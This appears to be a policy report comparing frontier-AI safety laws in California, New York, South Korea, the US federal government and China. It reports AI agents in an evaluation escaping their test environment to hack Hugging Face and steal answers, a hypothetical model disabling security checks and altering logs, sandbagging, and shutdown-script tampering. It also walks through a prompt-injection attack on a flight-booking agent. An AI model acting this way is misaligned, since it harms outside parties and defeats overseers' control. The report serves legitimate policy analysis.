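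The point about small models is sound, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than to exempt the largest ones. The point about settings applies poorly to general-purpose models, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous even if its developer knows that most customers use it to write emails.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. SB 53 is an attempt to turn that advice into law, and the Center calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Legislators weakened it further in response to opposition. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they removed a requirement for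 independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

### Who SB 53 covers and what it counts as catastrophic

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used for any later fine-tuning, and drops the training-cost test. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

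Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. A smaller company above the compute threshold must still issue a short report with each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up that has raised billions and sold almost nothing would have these duties without facing the fines.

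SB 53 therefore puts its main duties on an even narrower group than SB 1047 would have, and Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models applies at least as well to the law he signed. In its findings, the legislature accepted that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need further legislation.

A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

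- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition's clause on cyberattacks doesn't apply when criminals direct an attack and use a model as their tool, because people are overseeing the model. Many small losses from separate incidents don't add up to a catastrophe, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

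### When evasion or deception must be reported

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Developers therefore don't have to report every case in which a model evades control, even though evading control is part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 doesn't require a report, although the EU's Code of Practice would.

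The fourth kind is deception, which can be reportable even if it causes no harm. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. For example, a model that maintains a company's own software might disable a security check and then alter the logs so that staff don't notice. The company may have to tell the state even if it repairs everything the same afternoon. Researchers had studied such behaviour for years, but before the statute a company that found it could keep the finding to itself. Mandatory reporting gives officials a chance to learn of a dangerous tendency before anyone is hurt.

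The clause is still narrow. It covers only deception of the developer, not of customers, and it exempts tests designed to elicit deception. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether the risk has materially increased, a standard tied to 50 casualties or $1 billion. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so the duty depends on the company's monitoring, and deception that the company never detects goes unreported.

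### Frameworks, transparency reports and internal use

A large developer's framework must describe how the company defines dangerous levels of capability, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. It must also explain how the company reviews these matters before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

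The transparency report is due by the time a new or substantially modified model is released to customers. All frontier developers must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card, which many already publish with new models. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

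SB 53 is clearer than EU law about unreleased models. A large developer must assess the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, it sends a summary of any such assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can also file.

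The public will see little of what the office receives, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office is due to publish anonymised, aggregated information on incidents every year from 2027, so there is no official count yet of the reports from the law's first year.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The law also relies on employees to report problems that developers don't disclose. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

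The strongest part of this protection is the burden of proof. An employee who sues has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

However, covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds the same evidence while working on a product has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

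Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. It applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For the $1 billion training run in the earlier example, $1 million is one hundredth of the maximum penalty under SB 1047. Such a fine would have little effect on a company of this size, although the publicity and the lawsuit could hurt more.

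### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version included a ban, similar to SB 1047's, on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected in her memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

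The amended text, bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaces the original article with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, including the clause on deception, but drops the original ban on deployment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

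New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident. They must report it within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

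The larger difference between the New York and California laws may be institutional. The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a statement with this office naming their main owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement costs $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting duties that would help safety and transparency. California gave its emergency office no comparable power, and legislators removed the Attorney General's power to change, through regulation, which developers SB 53 covers.

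Companies that operate in both states can use largely the same documents. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as "another unique state standard" that is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state rules with a federal law.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much broader than the American laws. It supports the AI industry and sets rules for labelling AI-generated content and for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. Its duties for frontier models are in Article 32, which requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the models' risks throughout their life cycle, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Companies must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

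South Korea's Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can change more easily than a statute. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but the government also considers how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. When the Act took effect, officials said that no model in the world met the test. The research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The additional criteria, or the difficulty of verifying a foreign company's compute, may therefore matter more than the threshold.

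Korea's sanctions are the weakest of the three. If a company neglects its Article 32 duties, the minister can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. The company faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) only if it disobeys the order. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. A foreign company above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea whom the ministry can contact.

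However, the Korean minister's power to issue orders goes further than anything in SB 53, which only lets the state sue for money. In principle, Korea could order a developer to fix its risk management before continuing. The practical effect of this power is unclear while officials consider that the duty applies to no one.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Incident report due within | Maximum penalty |
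|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California; file an ownership statement and help to fund the regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
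| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus criteria on technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; submit results to the ministry | No fixed deadline in the Act | 30 million won, for disobeying an order; grace period of at least a year |

### The first year of SB 53

Most large developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53 required them. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law in December 2025. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, which was soon the subject of an accusation.

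In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework, which calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI said they were necessary only if a model was also highly autonomous, and admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release.

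This dispute shows that companies' promises are hard to enforce when they are vague. SB 1047 would have required developers to write protocols specific and objective enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed them. SB 53 has no such rule, though New York does require a framework that describes the company's practices "in detail".

The Hugging Face attack in July was a harder test. According to the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had instructed its models to hack as part of an evaluation, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. About 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 joined the attack, in effect to steal the evaluation's answers, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

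At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That follows from the law's definitions, since there are no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion. The deception clause would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself to get round its controls, and breaking out of a test environment isn't enough. In that case, the exemption for evaluations might not have protected OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

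SB 1047 would probably have required an incident in which hundreds of agents together attacked an outside company to be reported within 72 hours. It covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, as long as they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the state had to rely on what OpenAI and outside investigators chose to make public.

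California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The other main accusation is that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

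Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares, such as safety. A claim doesn't require a breach of SB 53, which expressly preserves duties under other laws. If the claim against OpenAI succeeds, a court could order the company to change how it tests its models, a remedy that SB 53 doesn't offer. A separate California statute prevents defendants in civil cases from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

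### The dispute over disclosure duties

The main objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that neither obliges a developer to withhold a dangerous model. If a company's tests show that its new model gives substantial help with making a dangerous pathogen, SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of this result by the time it releases the model. The company has to withhold the model only if its own framework requires it, and it can change the framework first and publish its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a very low floor, which amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

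The legislature responded to this objection in SB 53's findings, which state that the law aims to increase transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Disclosure is supposed to make such care more likely. Standardised reports let officials and outside researchers compare companies, early warnings give the government time to react, and the Attorney General can enforce published commitments. The legislature also left room for stricter rules when there is more evidence.

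A ban is hard to apply, as Hochul's complaint about specificity suggests, because there is no agreed method for deciding when the risk from a model becomes "unreasonable". SB 1047 would have left the question to the courts, which could have considered, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with similar models. A developer might have learned what the law required only after a disaster and a trial. The EU's Code avoids this problem only by letting signatories set their own limits.

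The drafters' reply is reasonable for a law meant to gather evidence, but it depends on the evidence reaching the state. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence didn't arrive through SB 53. That is a more damaging criticism than the lack of a ban, because gathering evidence is the law's purpose. The November lawsuit offers the drafters some support, because the state needs public statements to compare with a company's conduct in order to prove deception, and SB 53 requires developers to keep producing them.

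The sponsors of these laws don't seem to regard them as sufficient. On 4 September, Wiener, the New York assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and the Illinois state representative Daniel Didech asked leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". OpenAI said in August that its public support for SB 53 was part of an effort to raise safety standards across the industry. An expert quoted by Fortune suspected that the company's request to the state could also hinder competitors.

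California could close the reporting gap without reviving SB 1047 by requiring reports of serious escapes even when nobody is hurt. New York may not need a new statute to do this, since its office can consider additional reporting duties once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. The act would still give the office no power to stop a release.

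## United States federal orders and NIST's work on agent standards

Congress has not passed a frontier-model law like those of California and New York, so federal policy rests on presidential orders, government contracts and voluntary agreements with companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, has started work on standards for agents. NIST writes technical guidance and cannot fine AI companies.

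### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) imposed the only binding federal requirements that frontier developers have faced. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences, had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release the model, even if the results were alarming.

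President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. In a second order that week, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy (Fortune, 2025). That policy was to sustain American "global AI dominance", and officials had 180 days to write an action plan for it (Federal Register, 2025). The plan, *Winning the Race* (US federal government, 2025), mostly concerned building data centres faster and reducing regulation, but it kept a federal role in testing frontier models for national security risks.

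That role belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, responded to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos that are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that Trump had cancelled the release of another version more than a week earlier. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the milder final text cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30.

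The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process for identifying "covered frontier models". The government develops a classified benchmark, which companies may use to measure their models' hacking abilities. Under a voluntary framework, the developer of a covered model can give early access first to the government and then to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

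Early access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before criminals can use the same model. A water utility's engineers, for example, could use it to look for flaws in the software that controls a city's pumps. Thirty days may be enough for a large software company, but it is a short time for a rural hospital or a small utility with old equipment.

Choosing models by what they can do avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss a small but capable model. But the benchmark measures only hacking. A model that helps people make a pathogen, or that deceives its developer, could score low on it. Officials have good reason to keep the test secret, since a public version would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy also means that outsiders can't check which models qualify or whether the test is any good.

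The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for AI models. It also does not require companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios points out, so it requires less of developers than Biden's order did. It may still influence them indirectly. A legal briefing on Mondaq suggests that taking part could become an industry norm and that the benchmark could inform later regulation.

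Most of the firm instructions are for federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, is to issue binding directives on cyber defence, and the Attorney General is to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Latham & Watkins add that this priority covers people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The priority doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack very well, because the main federal hacking law requires intent and OpenAI had not told its models to attack another company.

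### NSPM-11 and the government as a customer

Three days after the June order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. The text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four "pillars":

- adoption, which means getting the most advanced models to national security staff without delay;
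- adaptation of commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers;
- assurance that systems are reliable, secure and controllable;
- accountability of commanders and agency heads for lawful use.

The third pillar requires testing only for AI that these agencies adopt. A developer can release the same model to the public without this testing. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for White House review. By the same date, they had to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect frontier models from theft and hostile distillation by rivals. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

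The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This limit on control after the sale is the hardest demand on developers that want federal contracts. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

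The military has an interest in this because it can't rely on a system that a supplier might switch off during an operation. But a developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model usually wants to restrict or replace it at once. Under such a contract, the company might have to persuade officials first, which makes the government's own ability to notice and correct failures much more important. NSPM-11 requires that ability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and directs agencies to prioritise research on it.

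NSPM-11 also replaced a Biden-era memorandum and its guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI. The new memorandum bans using AI for censorship and unlawful surveillance and requires respect for civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to those protections.

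### "Super intelligence" and the company accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI terminology and, with six company leaders, an accord on safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, treats the accord as part of the order, but the fuller account by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, identifies it as a separate document. The difference matters because an executive order binds federal agencies, while the accord is not legally binding.

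The White House's order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It creates no safety duties for developers. The legal definition stays the same for now, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends films is therefore "super intelligence" in federal documents, although researchers normally reserve the term for AI far more capable than humans. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Wiley warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

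The accord is more relevant to frontier risks. Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
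2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on the findings.

Banks use a similar arrangement so that the people who run a risky business aren't the only ones who judge its risks. The clause on hacking came after Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

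The accord goes further than state law in calling for outside audits, which legislators removed from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

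California could provide a way to enforce the four layers. If a large developer writes them into its safety framework under SB 53, the state can sue when the company doesn't follow them. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to leave them out, since doing so avoids that particular risk.

The administration prefers cooperation to regulation at home, as Vice President JD Vance stressed on the day of the signing (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). It has been less keen on cooperation abroad. Three days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

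### The attempt to override state laws

Federal pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can pre-empt state AI laws by passing a statute that says so, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with federal law. A president can't pre-empt state laws by executive order alone.

Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them from a budget bill. Trump then turned to executive action, signing an order in December 2025 against what the White House calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of varying state laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the department considers onerous. The law firm Lathrop GPM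 presents the June 2026 order as building on this one.

In the first case, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law has little to do with frontier safety, but a ruling could still matter to California and New York if it limited states' power to regulate AI companies based elsewhere.

Legislation would be more decisive. Around the beginning of June 2026, members of both parties released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws. The White House (2026) had published a national policy framework in March, but it was still only a proposal in July.

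Pre-emption would have some safety advantages if the federal law imposed duties at least as strong as the state rules it replaced. One national office could collect incident reports that now go to different states under different deadlines, and companies would have less reason to argue over which law applies. But the federal measures of 2026 do not require any reporting from frontier developers. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act and relied on the accord instead, the United States would lose its only enforceable frontier-safety rules.

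### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives adoption as much weight as security. According to the announcement, agents can work for hours, write code and shop, but companies may hesitate to use agents they can't trust or connect to other systems.

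The initiative has three pillars. The first is support for standards written by industry and for American leadership in international standards bodies. Under the second, NIST will encourage open-source protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging messages between programs. One example is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect models to tools and data. The third is research on the security and identity of agents.

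NIST began with a CAISI request for information on agent security, open for comment until 9 March. The request covered weaknesses specific to agents, including those that arise from tool use and from access to several systems. A briefing by Pillsbury (2026) lists the other main topics as human oversight, secure development, and the monitoring and logging of agents' actions. CAISI also announced virtual listening sessions from April on barriers to AI adoption in finance, health care and education.

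The security questions build on tests of agent hijacking through prompt injection that CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published in January 2025. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of attempts against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while new attacks that the testers designed for that model succeeded in 81%. The model is long out of date, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any agent tested only against known attacks.

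NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a separate concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents, with comments due by 2 April. The paper proposes exploring how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents, which may lead to a practical demonstration. NIST also promised research and guidelines under the initiative.

None of this binds companies, but Pillsbury expects it to influence purchasing requirements and supervision in regulated industries, as NIST's earlier guidance has. A future NIST standard for agents could also gain legal force in California under SB 53 if a large developer commits to it in its safety framework.

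### How an agent could book a flight

Suppose a woman in Boston asks an agent to book a return flight to Chicago for no more than $400. The simplest method is to give the agent her airline password. But then the airline couldn't tell her actions from the agent's, and the agent could do anything she can, including changing her email address or spending all her air miles.

Existing security standards allow a better arrangement. The first step is for the agent to prove which company runs it. That company gives the agent a secret cryptographic key and registers the matching public key. When the agent contacts the airline, the airline's server sends a random number. The software around the model signs the number with the secret key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. The model itself should never have access to the secret key, because an attacker could then trick it into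 revealing the key.

Next, the agent has to show whom it acts for. The traveller logs in on the airline's own page and chooses whether to let the agent book a flight. If she agrees, the airline issues a token, a signed digital pass that the agent must present with each request. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for this kind of permission, already lets people connect an app to an account without sharing their password. An extension of it can record both the user and the party acting for her.

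The token, or a record linked to it, also settles what the agent may do. For this trip it might contain:

- user: the traveller's account;
- acting party: the agent;
- permitted actions: search for flights and book one return flight between Boston and Chicago;
- spending limit: $400;
- expiry: one hour after issue.

Now suppose the agent looks up baggage rules on a website where someone has hidden an instruction to buy a $2,000 gift card. Even if the attacker fools the model into trying to make the purchase, the airline's server compares the request with the token and refuses it, because the token allows neither gift cards nor that amount.

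Checking bookings against the agent's permission doesn't stop every attack. The hidden text could instead lead the agent to choose a $399 flight that leaves at five in the morning and has two stops. The server would accept the booking because every detail is within the permission. The airline could ask the traveller to confirm the itinerary before it charges her. This adds one approval before a mistake costs her money, and the agent can still search on its own.

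The problem is harder when one agent delegates to another. If the first agent asks a second one to find a hotel, the second should receive a new token that covers only hotels. Each token should record the chain of delegation so that the traveller can find out which agent made a bad booking. She also needs to be able to cancel the permission, and the cancellation has to reach every agent in the chain.

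### The risks that agent standards leave out

NIST's agent work mainly addresses hijacking, excessive permissions and unauthorised actions. These are frontier risks because an agent with access to a power company's systems can do far more damage than one that books flights. The same checks apply to both. Good logs can also expose some deception. If a flight-booking agent tells a traveller that no cheap flights were available, the airline's records will show whether it searched for any.

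Permission systems are weaker against models that can hack. They depend on an agent presenting its own token and accepting a refusal, but a capable model could look for a flaw in the server or steal someone else's token. The models that attacked Hugging Face broke in without permission. Strict limits on network access and fast detection are more useful in such cases, and NIST's questions about monitoring could lead to guidance on both. However, guidance for companies that use agents would not require a developer to secure its own laboratory.

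Agent identity also does little to prevent deliberate misuse. A criminal can run an agent under a valid identity or use one that has none. Services could refuse unidentified agents, which would make attackers easier to trace, but to do this they would have to reliably distinguish agents from people.

The initiative's announced work does not include tests for sandbagging or for help with biological weapons. CAISI covers the weapons risk in its voluntary model evaluations. The broadest federal commitment on deception and loss of control is the September accord's pledge to monitor alignment, and the companies decide how to carry it out.

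## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a voluntary document that classifies AI risks and recommends countermeasures. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new edition every September since 2024. Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, covers models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers or attack outside systems unprompted.

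*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, likens the framework to the risk-management guidance that NIST writes for American companies. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the US.

### Who writes it, and how it gains force

TC260 is formally part of China's national standards system, but it works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee as a channel for the CAC's influence. Contributors to the 2025 edition included Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the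 drafters of version 3.0 included the CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies.

The regulator and companies therefore both help write advice that the regulator may later require companies to follow. This should keep the recommendations practical, but it also gives companies a chance to steer the text towards what they already do.

As the lawyer Zhang explains in *China*, the framework's first edition was neither a law nor a national standard, and version 3.0 isn't mandatory either. Companies can't be fined just for ignoring the framework. But the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI products. A company that departs from it should therefore be ready to explain why.

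Technical standards are the more important route to legal force. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. Working groups then write the individual standards. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended. By October 2025, the plan's standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect.

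Ten days after publishing the framework's second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. It had already issued a practice guideline on emergency response, which explains how to classify and grade AI security incidents. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, points out in *AI Safety in China #23* that the guideline does not explicitly address frontier risks.

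Labelling probably came first because officials can easily check whether a video carries a label, and because control of online content has long been the CAC's main concern. Compliance with a standard on deception is much harder to check because models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in tests.

### How the treatment of frontier risks changed

| Risk | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
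|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | A governing principle, with human control and emergency stops | Behaviour that models have already shown, such as disabling a shutdown script |
| Weapons misuse | AI could lower the expertise needed to make weapons | Extremists could retrieve weapons knowledge through AI | General principles call for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks |
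| Cyberattack | People use AI to automate attacks | Not among the main revisions | Agents may also attack without an instruction |
| Open-source models | Flaws spread to products built on a model | Criminals could train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't update every copy |

The first edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. It listed loss of control last, under ethics. TC260 described a future in which AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from humans. The closest countermeasure to this risk was to recommend effective emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors.

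TC260 was more concrete about misuse. It was concerned that AI could help people without expert training design or acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that attackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws automatically. It advised developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training. It also proposed a register of AI systems above an unspecified level of computing and reasoning capacity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credits the first edition with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

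Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to the governing principles, China Daily reported. The first edition had four principles, which covered matters such as agile governance and international cooperation. The fifth is titled "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" in the current English text. A new appendix on trustworthy AI recommended human control at critical stages of an AI system, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers, which cut a system off automatically, and "one-click control", which lets a person do so.

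TC260 says the principle's aim is that AI should always remain under human control. It doesn't specify how much control is enough, or how long people must be without it before it counts as lost. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, also has a broader meaning than the English phrase usually does. The 2025 edition refers to "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a problem of misuse. Version 3.0 uses the same word for a single robot that malfunctions and sets off a chain of accidents. Counting the term's appearances could easily lead a reader to overestimate how much of the text concerns AI that evades human oversight.

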